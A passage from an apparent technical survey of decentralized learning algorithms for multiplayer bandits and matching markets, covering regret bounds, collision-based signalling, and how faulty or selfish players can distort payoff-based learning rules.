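2. **Game of Thrones**, for c₂k^δ rounds. The players run a modified two-mood rule with their estimates as payoffs.
3. **Exploitation**, for c₃2^k rounds. Each player repeats a single item.

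The designer can choose any positive values for c₁, c₂, c₃ and δ. The exploitation phase doubles in length with each epoch, so learning takes a shrinking share of the rounds. With c₁ = 500, c₂ = c₃ = 6,000 and δ = 0, the first ten epochs last 12.3 million rounds, and the players spend 65,000 of these on the first two phases.

The estimates only have to be accurate enough to identify the best assignment. Errors of up to 1/(2N) of the gap between the best total and the next best are always small enough. In the example, this limit is 0.058. In 500 rounds of exploration, each player is alone on each item about 74 times. With the noise that Bistritz and Leshem simulate, the average of 74 rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.026.

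In the second phase, a player looks only at whether its reward is zero. If it is not, the player uses its estimate for that item as the payoff, so noise never disturbs a content player. This requires rewards that are never exactly zero by chance. Otherwise, each player needs separate feedback on whether it has collided. Players choose items as under the original rule, with ε^c as a content player's trial probability. They then update their moods and benchmarks as follows:

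- A content player that repeats its benchmark item without a collision stays content.
- In all other cases, the player makes the item it has just chosen its benchmark. After a collision it becomes discontent. Without one, it becomes content with probability (u/m)·ε^(m−u) and discontent otherwise, where u is its payoff and m is its highest estimate for any item.

#### Why collisions are enough

The proof for the original two-mood rule requires an interdependent game, and this game is not interdependent. If players 1 and 2 choose the same item, both get zero, and player 3 cannot change that. Under the original rule, they could both become content with zero, and player 3 could not make them discontent. Bistritz and Leshem prevent this by never letting a player become content after a collision. Every content player is therefore alone on its item, and any searching player can make it discontent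 by colliding with it. This allows discontent to spread without interdependence.

The modified rule also allows more frequent trials because it permits a smaller constant c. It only requires c to exceed the sum of the players' highest payoffs minus the best total, which is 2.0 − 1.55 = 0.45 in the example. The general theorem for the original rule requires c to be at least 3. In their simulations, Bistritz and Leshem choose c so that the players make about two trials in each Game of Thrones phase. With c = 3 and ε = 0.01, the players would make about one trial every 56 phases.

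As in the original rule, players settle more easily on assignments with a high total. At ε = 0.01, three searching players all settle on the best assignment in 5.2 per cent of the rounds in which it comes up, compared with 0.2 per cent for the second best.

#### How a player picks its final item

During the second phase, the Game of Thrones phase, each player counts the rounds in which it played each item and was content at the end. In the exploitation phase, it plays the item with the highest count over roughly the last half of the Game of Thrones phases so far.

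Players cannot see the whole assignment, so the items they pick from their separate counts might not belong to the same assignment. Bistritz and Leshem rule this out by proving that, if ε is small enough, the group spends more than half of its time at the best assignment in the long run. Each player therefore plays its own item in that assignment more than half the time. The proof requires a single best assignment, which the estimates give with probability 1 when rewards are random with a continuous distribution.

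#### What regret the algorithm guarantees

A run of T rounds contains about log₂(T/c₃) epochs. The first two phases of epoch k add at most a constant times k^δ to the regret, so over all epochs they add about log^(1+δ) T. A wrong choice in the exploitation phase adds regret proportional to 2^k, so its probability must fall faster than 2^(−k). The slowly growing factor k^δ eventually ensures this, even if the designer knows nothing about the rewards. The total regret then grows like log^(1+δ) T, where δ can be as small as desired. The 2018 conference version had a bound close to log² T.

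In simulations of the example with δ = 0, every exploitation phase after the second epoch used the best assignment. The regret was between 400 and 700 times log₂ T, which is 8,000 to 14,000 over a million rounds. With five players and random average rewards, the group soon earned more than 90 per cent of the maximum.

In *A Practical Algorithm for Multiplayer Bandits when Arm Means Vary Among Players* (2019), Boursier, Kaufmann and colleagues point out two practical weaknesses of the theorem. It holds only when T is large enough, with no threshold given in terms of known quantities, and the required ε depends on the rewards the players are trying to learn. Bistritz and Leshem respond that a rough bound on the rewards is enough to choose ε, and that their results hardly changed when ε varied over four orders of magnitude.

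### Collisions as signals

Players can also use collisions to communicate. Boursier and Perchet (2018), in *SIC-MMAB*, study the easier case in which an item has the same average reward for every player. Players first choose items at random until each is alone on one. They then move through the items in a fixed pattern, and each player uses the collisions to work out how many players there are and its own rank among them.

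After this, the players alternate between testing items and reporting results. To send the number 5, or 101 in binary, a player picks the receiver's item, then its own, then the receiver's again. The receiver keeps picking the same item and reads a collision as 1 and a normal reward as 0. Once all the players have the same averages, they drop the items that are clearly too poor and divide the best ones among themselves.

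For large T, the regret matches that of a central controller up to a constant factor. This contradicted two published lower bounds, which implied that the lack of a controller would multiply the regret by the number of players. Boursier and Perchet describe the method as "hacking" the standard model and call its assumption that all players start at the same time unrealistic.

When rewards differ between players, they have to compare whole assignments instead of single items. In the algorithm M-ETC-Elim, by Boursier, Kaufmann and colleagues, one player becomes the leader and the others are followers:

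1. The leader tells each follower through collisions which items to test. The players then test one candidate assignment at a time.
2. The followers send their averages back through collisions.
3. The leader works out the best assignment for the current estimates. It drops a player-item pair if even the best assignment that contains the pair is clearly worse.
4. If only one candidate assignment is left, the players use it for the rest of the run.

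With three items and a planned run of a million rounds, the players need about 52 rounds to establish their ranks. If the best assignment is unique, the regret is of order N³K·log T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the best total and the next best. If several assignments tie for best, the bound grows slightly faster than log T. On the three-player example, M-ETC-Elim had far lower regret than Game of Thrones, which ran with Bistritz and Leshem's settings.

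*Heterogeneous Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits* (Shi, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) presents BEACON, an algorithm that reduces the number of messages. A follower reports its average for an item only after roughly doubling its number of tests of that item, and it sends only the change since its last report, without the leading zeros. BEACON's regret is of order N²K·log T/Δ, which matches the lower bound for a central controller up to logarithmic factors in K. In tests with five players and five items, its regret was about a sixth of M-ETC-Elim's and less than a hundredth of Game of Thrones'.

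#### Are these methods communication-free?

All these methods fit the definition of a payoff-based rule if a player can recognise a collision, so the definition does not distinguish Game of Thrones from the signalling methods. In their survey, Boursier and Perchet classify Game of Thrones as communication through collisions.

The signalling methods require players to agree beforehand on a code, a common numbering of the items and an order in which to signal. A single misread collision can corrupt a number, although players can repeat each bit to guard against this. Under Game of Thrones, a collision only makes the players involved search again, and no player has to know the number of players, elect a leader or compute the best assignment. All players must still start each phase at the same time, because a player that is still exploring would collide with players that are already exploiting.

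Players who cannot use collisions at all have worse guarantees. *Meet Me at the Arm* (2025) credits Liu and Sellke with a proof that regret of order 1/Δ is impossible without some form of communication. Boursier and Perchet's survey describes a method by Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke with regret of order √(T log T) when each item's average reward is the same for every player. The players agree in advance on a map from estimates to assignments that gives players with similar estimates different items, so with high probability they never collide. However, the regret also contains a factor of N·K^5.5, which for ten items is more than 300,000 times the number of players.

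### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

For random rewards, recent work has mainly improved how the players share losses and how well methods handle less regular conditions. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the case where each item has the same average reward for every player. In some earlier methods, the leader did all the testing and took all the resulting losses, or some players kept the best items for themselves. In the paper's method, the players take turns on the best items and share the testing equally. Both the group's regret and each player's regret are close to the best possible, and the number of bits the players exchange grows only as log log T.

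*Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers rewards that differ between players. Its regret bound has one term that grows with T at close to the best possible rate, and another for the number of rounds in which an attacker interferes with an item.

| Method | Average rewards | Growth of regret | What players need besides a common clock |
|---|---|---|---|
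| Game of Thrones | Differ by player | log^(1+δ) T | A small enough ε |
| M-ETC-Elim | Differ by player | N³K·log T/Δ, if the best assignment is unique | Item numbering, an upper bound on T |
| BEACON | Differ by player | N²K·log T/Δ, up to log factors in K | Item numbering |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | Same for all | log T, near the best possible | Item numbering, T |

The rewards may also change arbitrarily over time. *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (Gan, 2026) assumes that an adversary fixes all rewards in advance, the same for every player, and that a player who receives zero cannot tell whether it has collided. Earlier regret bounds grew like T^0.75 for two players and T^0.9 for five, and researchers had conjectured that two players could not do better than T^(2/3). Gan proved a bound of order N^1.5·√(KT),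 up to logarithmic factors, and gives a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

Gan's players still signal through collisions. In each signalling round, a random schedule selects some bits of the message and the sender computes their parity. The sender joins the receiver's item if the parity is 0 and stays away if it is 1. When the receiver gets a positive reward, it knows the sender stayed away, which gives it one equation about the message. It learns nothing from a zero reward. After enough positive rewards, it can solve for the message.

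An adversary can delay a message by setting rewards to zero. This adds no regret in a round where every item's reward is zero, because the best assignment would also get zero. The guarantee requires each player to know its own rank, N, K and T, and all players to share a fixed public table.

Assignment is also harder when players are not always active. *Approximating Optimal Policies in Heterogeneous Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2026) describes finding the best allocation for players that differ in both rewards and activity as an open problem, even when a planner knows all the averages. A greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1/e of the optimum, about 37 per cent. If it handles the most active players first, the guarantee rises to 1/√e, about 61 per cent.

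Few of these methods are ready for real networks. Boursier and Perchet point out that the reward lost to signalling is small compared with T but can be large when there are many players and items. They also describe a field test in Rennes where a single device used a standard bandit method to choose among three radio channels. After 129 transmissions, it had twice the transmission rate of devices that chose at random.

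### When the items have preferences too

In two-sided markets, such as labour markets and online platforms, both sides care about the match. Proposers choose whom to approach, and acceptors each accept at most one proposal. A matching is stable if no proposer and acceptor both prefer each other to their current partners. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1962 that every such market has a stable matching, and gave a procedure that finds one when all preferences are known.

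A stable matching need not have the highest total payoff. Here is a market with two proposers and two acceptors, with the proposer's payoff first:

| | Acceptor A | Acceptor B |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer 1** | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5 |
| **Proposer 2** | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.4 |

If proposer 1 matches with B and proposer 2 with A, the total payoff is 2.6. But proposer 1 and A both prefer each other to their current partners, so this matching is unstable. The only stable matching pairs proposer 1 with A and proposer 2 with B, and its total is 2.0. The gap is also 0.6 if only the proposers' payoffs count, since their totals are 1.6 and 1.0.

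If A and B were radio channels, both assignments would be equilibria, because proposer 1 would collide with proposer 2 if it moved to A. Game of Thrones would then favour the assignment worth 1.6. Here A accepts proposer 1 and rejects proposer 2, so the better assignment is not an equilibrium. A designer who wants the highest total payoff should therefore not let acceptors choose between proposals in this way, but stability matters when participants can leave their partners.

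### Learning a stable matching

In *Learning Optimal Stable Matches in Decentralized Markets with Unknown Preferences*, Shah, Ferguson and Marden (2024) give proposers a payoff-based rule for finding out which acceptors they prefer. The acceptors already know their preferences and always accept the best proposal. The pure equilibria of this game correspond to the stable matchings. The game is not interdependent, since nobody can displace a proposer whose partner ranks it first. Pradelski and Young's theorem for trial-and-error learning therefore does not apply, and the new rule changes what the moods do:

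- **Content.** The proposer normally returns to the same acceptor. With probability ε it tries a random one, and with probability ε² it makes no proposal in that round. If a trial pays more, it switches with a probability that rises with the gain.
- **Watchful.** As in trial-and-error learning, a second low payoff in a row makes it discontent.
- **Discontent.** Instead of acting at random in every round, it stays out of the market, except that with probability ε^1.5 it tries a random acceptor. If the trial succeeds, it settles there with a probability that rises with the payoff.

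Some markets have several stable matchings. Suppose proposer 1 prefers A and proposer 2 prefers B, while A prefers proposer 2 and B prefers proposer 1. Both full matchings are stable. One gives both proposers their first choice, and the other gives both acceptors theirs. Shah and colleagues prove that, under their rule with a small enough ε, the group is at the proposers' best stable matching with probability as close to 1 as desired in every sufficiently late round.

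They also simulated a market with three proposers and three acceptors from 1,000 starting points, using ε = 0.001. The share of runs that were at a stable matching levelled off within 10,000 rounds, while the share at the stable matching best for the proposers was still rising. The theorem does not give a rate of convergence.

In *Trial-and-Error Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets* (Shah, Ferguson and Marden, 2024), the acceptors do not know their own preferences either. Each acceptor sees only the proposals it receives. When a new proposer approaches a content acceptor, the acceptor tries the match and can keep the new partner if the payoff is higher. Shah and colleagues prove that if both sides follow such trial-and-error rules, the group is at some stable matching with a probability as close to 1 as desired.

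They also prove that if the proposers follow the trial-and-error rule and the acceptors know this, the acceptors can reach their best stable matching by following a different rule. The market with two stable matchings shows why. If A and B kept turning down the proposers they like less, the proposers would earn nothing from their first choices and eventually settle for their second choices, which would give both acceptors their first choices.

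Both papers assume that the same partner always yields the same payoff. Etesami and Srikant (2024), in *Decentralized and Uncoordinated Learning of Stable Matchings*, allow noisy payoffs and require no synchronised phases. A proposer that an acceptor turns down learns only that fact. If proposer i approaches acceptor j with probability xᵢⱼ and values it at vᵢⱼ, its expected payoff is

Uᵢ = Σⱼ vᵢⱼ·xᵢⱼ·Πₖ(1 − xₖⱼ),

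where the product runs over the proposers k that acceptor j prefers to i. It is the probability that none of them approaches j in the same round. The pure equilibria of this game are exactly the stable matchings.

Etesami and Srikant use the exponential weights method, in which a proposer shifts probability towards acceptors that have given it high payoffs. They prove that in hierarchical markets, regret relative to the stable matching grows only like log T. A market is hierarchical if some proposer and acceptor are each other's first choice, and the same holds among the remaining players each time such a pair is removed. The first two-by-two market has this structure, so the proposers would learn the stable matching worth 2.0 rather than the matching worth 2.6.

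In general markets, exponential weights are guaranteed to converge only from starting points close enough to a stable matching. For these markets, Etesami and Srikant provide a second algorithm that reaches a stable matching from any starting point with probability as close to 1 as desired, but more slowly. It relies on the game being weakly acyclic. Earlier researchers had shown that random better or best replies can take exponentially long to reach a stable matching in the worst case, even when all participants know their preferences.

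## When one player does not follow the rule

The guarantee for the two-mood rule assumes that every player follows it, but a turbine's controller can jam, or the owner of a radio can install different software. Shah and Marden study groups in which one player, the deviant, does something else while the others follow the rule. They start with two simple faults from earlier work. In *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*, Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019) considered a "confused" player, who acts at random, and a "stubborn" player, who never changes its action. They found that, under certain conditions, a single such player can change the long-run behaviour of everybody else.

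Most of Shah and Marden's examples use this prisoner's dilemma, in which A means cooperating:

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both players follow the rule and ε is small, they spend most of their time at (A, A), which has the highest total payoff, 1.

### A player that acts at random

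Suppose player 1 picks A or B at random in every round. As soon as player 1 switches, which takes two rounds on average, player 2 receives a payoff different from the one it has stored and almost always becomes discontent. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the share of rounds in which player 2 is content from about 21 per cent to about 13 per cent.

The same thing happens in any interdependent game. The random player makes the others discontent, just as a discontent player would, and discontent spreads until nobody is content. Discontent spreads without any unlikely event, but becoming content always requires one, so as ε goes to zero the others are discontent almost all the time and the group plays every action profile equally often.

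In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives an average total payoff of 0.75. If player 2 always played A, the average would be 0.9, even if player 1 acted at random.

### A player that always repeats one action

Now suppose player 1 always plays A, its part of the best profile. Player 2 then gets 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B, as in the one-player example used earlier to explain stochastic stability, so the rule favours B. When player 2 plays B, the total payoff falls from 1 to 0.8 and player 1 receives nothing. If player 1 followed the rule, it would almost certainly start searching when player 2 tried B. Because player 1 keeps playing A instead, player 2 can keep its gain.

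The two-vehicle game with equal-share payoffs has the same weakness. If vehicle 1 gets stuck on target L, vehicle 2 joins it, because joining pays 5 and going to S pays 4. The pair then covers a total value of 10 instead of 14.

With three players, a fault can do much more damage. Each cell in Shah and Marden's second example lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3:

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 plays A | Total | Player 3 plays B | Total |
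|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, A** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 |
| **A, B** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **B, A** | 0, 0.1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **B, B** | 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.2 |

The game is interdependent, and the best profile is (A, B, B), with a total payoff of 1. When player 3 plays B, player 2 cannot change player 1's payoff directly, because player 1 receives 0 for A and 0.1 for B whatever player 2 does. But player 2 can make player 3 search by changing player 3's payoff. Once player 3 tries A, player 1's payoff depends on whether its action matches player 2's, so player 1 can become discontent too.

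If player 3 is stuck on B, its action in the best profile, this chain breaks. Player 1 learns to play B, which raises its own payoff by 0.1 and lowers player 2's by up to 0.8. The only stochastically stable profile is (B, B, B), where players 1 and 2 receive a total of 0.2 instead of 0.9.

The minimum tree resistance is 3c + 1.9b for (B, B, B) and 3c + 2b for (A, B, B), a difference of only 0.1b. With b = 1, player 1 still plays A about 39 per cent of the time at ε = 0.01, but only about 20 per cent at ε = 0.000001. Lowering ε, which usually improves the outcome, makes it worse here.

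### A player with a different parameter

The remaining deviants act in their own interest. In Shah and Marden's acceptance probability, ε^(b(1−u)), a larger b makes a player pickier. If player j uses bⱼ while everyone else uses b, the group favours the profiles that maximise

(the sum of the others' payoffs) + (bⱼ/b)·Uⱼ.

The parameter c determines how often a player tries something new. As long as c is at least the number of players, its value does not affect which profiles the group favours.

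Suppose player 2 uses b = ½ in the prisoner's dilemma and player 1 switches from ½ to 1. Player 1's payoff now counts twice as much as player 2's. The weighted sum is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 at (A, A), 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 at (B, A), 0.8 at (A, B) and 0.6 at (B, B). The group therefore favours (B, A), where player 1 receives 0.8 instead of 0.5 and player 2 receives nothing.

The advantage is small at realistic exploration rates. Settling has a resistance of 0.70 at (B, A) and 0.75 at (A, A), so at ε = 0.01 the players spend only about 1.3 times as many rounds at (B, A) as at (A, A), ignoring constant factors.

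Shah and Marden restrict b to at most 1, so a deviant cannot raise its weight this way if everyone else already uses 1. But a deviant need not obey this limit. With b = 2 against b = 1, settling has a resistance of 1.4 at (B, A) and 1.5 at (A, A), and the group again favours (B, A).

### A player with a purpose-built rule

Shah and Marden also design a rule with which a deviant can secure its highest possible payoff in any interdependent game. The deviant has the same two moods but behaves as follows:

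1. While content, it repeats its action and never tries another. If its payoff u has not changed, it becomes discontent with probability ε^Φ(u), where Φ rises with u.
2. If its payoff has changed, it stays content with probability ε^Ψ(u), where Ψ falls as u rises, and otherwise becomes discontent.
3. While discontent, it acts at random and settles with probability ε^Ψ(u).

The deviant thus leaves every profile that gives it less than its maximum payoff, unsettling the whole group each time. Φ must lie between 0 and the number of players N, and Ψ between 0 and 1. To make the deviant selective enough, Φ − Ψ must also exceed N − 1 at its highest payoff and be negative at that payoff minus the smallest gap between any two of its payoffs.

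In the prisoner's dilemma, the highest payoff is 0.8 and the smallest gap is 0.2. Shah and Marden use Φ(u) = 2/(1 + e^(7−10u)) and Ψ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(10u−7)). The difference Φ − Ψ is about 1.19 at 0.8 and −0.19 at 0.6, so both conditions hold, and the only stochastically stable profile is (B, A). At ε = 0.001, the deviating player abandons mutual cooperation after about five rounds on average, but stays at (B, A) for about 24,000 rounds.

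If player 1 had simply repeated B, player 2 would have learned to play B too, leaving player 1 with 0.2. The purpose-built rule instead relies on a searching player occasionally accepting even a payoff of 0 and then repeating its action. The deviating player waits for this to happen at the right profile. It only needs to know the number of players, its own highest payoff and its smallest payoff gap.

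### What no payoff-based rule can guarantee

Shah and Marden prove two theorems that show these weaknesses are not specific to the two-mood rule. The first, on faults, is that no payoff-based rule can reach the highest total payoff in every interdependent game when one player acts at random, or when one is stuck on an action that belongs to an optimal profile. Nor can any such rule always find the best profile for the remaining players, given a stuck player's action.

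The main statement is almost trivial for random players. If one player in the prisoner's dilemma plays A only half the time, the pair cannot play (A, A) more than half the time, whatever the other does. Shah and Marden add that a fairer goal, maximising the others' expected total payoff, also cannot be achieved in some interdependent games.

The proof for stuck players compares two versions of the three-player game, with player 3 stuck on B in both:

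- In the original game, player 1 must play A, because (A, B, B) is the best profile.
- In the modified game, the payoffs at (A, B, B) are 0, 0 and 0.1. This game is also interdependent, but every optimal profile in which player 3 plays B now requires player 1 to play B.

Player 1 receives 0 for A and 0.1 for B in both games. A payoff-based rule uses only these payoffs, so player 1 behaves the same way in both games, and that behaviour must be wrong in one of them. The front turbine of a wind farm has the same problem, but there the designer can see in advance that the game isn't interdependent, whereas here the problem appears only after a player has failed.

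The second theorem concerns incentives. If a payoff-based rule leads to the highest total payoff in every interdependent game, there is an interdependent game in which some player gains by switching to another payoff-based rule. The deviant can keep the designer's rule and simply feed it false payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose player 1 relabels its payoffs in this way:

| Received payoff | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
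|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff fed to the rule** | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Both players now behave exactly as they would if player 1's false payoffs were real. The game with those payoffs is still interdependent, because different payoffs stay different after relabelling. The rule therefore selects the profile with the highest sum of player 2's true payoff and player 1's false one. The sums are 0.52 at (A, A), 0.8 at (A, B), 0.9 at (B, A) and 0.21 at (B, B), so the players end up at (B, A). Player 1's true payoff there is 0.8, compared with the 0.5 it would have received by being truthful.

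The theorem does not imply that a deviant can gain in every game. In the two-vehicle game with equal-share payoffs, a selfish vehicle would secure L, and the pair would still cover 14.

### Faults in machines that run the designer's code

An operator that runs the same code on all its turbines has no reason to falsify their payoffs, so the first theorem matters more in that case. The second theorem can still apply by accident, since a faulty sensor also relabels payoffs. If one turbine's meter reads 10 per cent too high, its output has a weight of 1.1 in the sum the group maximises.

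Shah and Marden suggest two ways to make learning more robust: rules that do not rely on interdependence, and communication between players. Payoff-based log-linear learning with marginal-contribution payoffs does not rely on interdependence. If one player is stuck, the system objective G is still an exact potential for the others, so they favour the profiles with the highest G that the stuck player's action allows. When vehicle 1 jams on L, vehicle 2 has a marginal contribution of 0 on L and 4 on S, so it goes to S and the pair covers 14. This does not contradict the first theorem, because the designer has chosen payoffs that reflect each player's effect on the group.

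A stuck player can still lead log-linear learners to a worse outcome if they benefit from copying it. Suppose ten players stand in a ring, and each receives 1.2 for every neighbour that matches it on X and 1 for every neighbour that matches it on Y. The potential is 12 if everyone plays X and 10 if everyone plays Y. If one player is stuck on Y, the potential is 9.6 when the other nine play X and 10 when they play Y. The nine therefore move to Y, and their combined payoff is 18 instead of the 19.2 they would get by all playing X.

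An attacker could use this effect deliberately. In *Security Against Impersonation Attacks in Distributed Systems*, Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) study coordination games of this kind in which an adversary poses as a friendly player. *The Impact of Complex and Informed Adversarial Behavior in Graphical Coordination Games* (2019) extends the analysis to adversaries that change their behaviour over time.

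Communication helps when marginal contributions are unavailable, as on a wind farm. In the three-player game, a single link from player 2 to player 1 would fix the problem under the method of Menon and Baras, in which players broadcast whether they are content. Player 1 would hear that player 2 is discontent and start searching too, and the two would favour (A, B), their best option while player 3 plays B. In general, to tolerate any one stuck machine, the network needs enough links that the remaining players can all still influence one another without it.

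The one-bit method of Kiremitci and colleagues also works with a stuck player if its messages remain honest. In the three-player game, players 1 and 2 would collect most of their points at (A, B, B). The players stop searching after a fixed number of rounds, so a random player cannot keep the others searching forever.

However, the transmitter is one more component that can fail. If one machine always broadcasts a 0, the players never award any points, and under Menon and Baras's method everyone who hears it keeps becoming discontent. Lost messages are less of a problem. In a simulation by Kiremitci and Sayin, seven players with three actions each signalled over a network with random dropouts, and their total payoff levelled off near the maximum.

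An operator who can reach all the machines can also test them directly. If the operator tells every player to act at random for twenty rounds, a healthy machine with four actions has less than a 1 in 200 billion chance of repeating the same action throughout. If the operator tells them all to repeat their last action, a machine that acts at random will soon show a different one.

Healthy machines can also cause problems if their settings differ. Logit dynamics apply log-linear choice to large populations. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) gives a numerical example in which 55 per cent of the agents in each of two populations have a noise level of 0.55 and the others have 0.01. This mixture can make miscoordination between the populations stable.

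Using different learning rules does less harm when two players have exactly opposite interests. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) presents families of convergent rules for such games, including fictitious play, in which a player responds to how often the other has played each action.

### Agents with different owners

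Independent owners have a reason to falsify payoffs, and they can do so without any programming. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study owners who enter their private figures into learning software that plays for them. In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, each with a true cost of 1/2 per unit. If both enter their true costs, each earns 1/36. If only one enters 3/8 instead, its software sets a higher output, the rival's software sets a lower one, and the misreporting firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both misreport optimally, each enters 2/5 and earns only 1/50. In another example, misreporting makes both owners better off, so the effect on the group depends on the game.

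Seeing the other players' actions does not remove the incentive to deviate from the rule. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) considers uncoupled rules that reach a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. In one two-by-two example, both players receive 13 at the only equilibrium. If the row player acts as if a different action were her best one, the column player adjusts, which raises her payoff to 15 and lowers his to 7. The result holds even if the rule only has to reach equilibrium in potential games, or in games with two players and two actions each.

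Schipper also identifies classes of games without this problem, including common-interest games, in which one payoff combination is better for everybody than any other. If a designer pays every owner the system objective, nobody can gain by leading the group away from the optimum. This only works if the owners care more about those payments than about anything else they could gain from the outcome.

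With marginal-contribution payoffs, a player can gain by not following the rule. In the game with targets L, M and T, the optimum has vehicle 1 on M and vehicle 2 on L, and vehicle 1 receives 9. If vehicle 1 always chooses L instead, vehicle 2 moves to T. Vehicle 1 then receives 10, but the pair covers targets worth 11 instead of 19. With equal-share payoffs, vehicle 2 would stay on L and vehicle 1 would receive 5.

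Messages do not remove the incentive to break the rule either. Under Kiremitci and colleagues' method, player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma could choose to broadcast a 1 only when its payoff is 0.8. The players would then award points only at (B, A).

#### Selfish players who need different items

*Selfish Robustness and Equilibria in Multi-Player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2020) proves similar results for players who each need a different item, such as a radio channel. If players see only their own rewards, no rule can combine low regret with protection against a selfish player. Such a player can always choose the best item, so any others who try that item collide and receive nothing, exactly as if it were worthless. A rule with low regret makes players stop trying worthless items, so the selfish player soon has the best item to itself.

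When players can see collisions but value the items differently, a selfish player can pretend to have other preferences. In the three-player example from Game of Thrones, player 3 receives 0.4 under the best assignment. If it acts as if item 3 were worth 1 and the others nothing, the assignment that gives it item 3 appears to total 1.35, more than any other assignment. Player 3 then receives 0.8, and the true total falls from 1.55 to 1.15.

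Boursier and Perchet therefore replace the best assignment with one that players cannot manipulate. The players choose in a random order, and each takes its favourite among the remaining items. In the example, the total averages 1.125 over the six possible orders, about 73 per cent of the optimum.

Communication and punishment can make the rule robust if all players value the items alike. Players signal through collisions, so an intruder can turn a 0 into a 1 by causing an extra collision, but cannot turn a 1 into a 0. The receiver repeats each message to the sender, who can tell whether anybody has altered it. Two leaders must also agree on the statistics, after discarding the highest and lowest report for each item. If the players detect interference, they choose items at random for the rest of the run, with probabilities that make every item unattractive. With three players and three items,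 a player who deviates then earns at most about 44 per cent of the average reward it would have earned by cooperating.

Boursier and Perchet extend the method to players whose values differ slightly, but it is not known whether a robust rule exists for arbitrary values. The punishment also hurts every player, and a broken radio that causes collisions could trigger it.

Protection against faults can conflict with protection against selfishness. If a faulty device blocks a channel, the others should move away, but if a selfish device blocks it, moving away rewards that device, so the others should keep colliding with it. Players who see only their own payoffs cannot tell whether the device is faulty or selfish.

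#### Learners that an opponent cannot steer

Other researchers look for rules under which an opponent gains nothing by changing its behaviour over time to influence the learner. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) identifies low swap regret as the key property for a single learner without a budget. Swap regret measures how much more the learner could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Many common learning rules lack this protection, including multiplicative weights. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) explains that an opponent can gain a fixed amount per round by steering learners that use multiplicative weights, but that computing a nearly optimal way to do so is hard. Steering players who follow the two-mood rule is much easier, since Shah and Marden's deviant needs only three numbers.

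With several learners, low swap regret for each is no longer enough to stop an opponent from gaining by adapting to them. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers on an online marketplace whose owner can adapt to their pricing software. Each seller randomises separately, so together they cannot produce every joint distribution that a single learner could. The paper constructs rules that give every learner low swap regret, and if all the learners follow them, the opponent gains nothing by adapting. But the learners must know one another's payoff functions, observe the opponent's actions and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. The paper also proves that no polynomial-time rules can provide this joint protection in general, even with a weaker regret guarantee, unless computing Nash equilibria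 is much easier than researchers believe.
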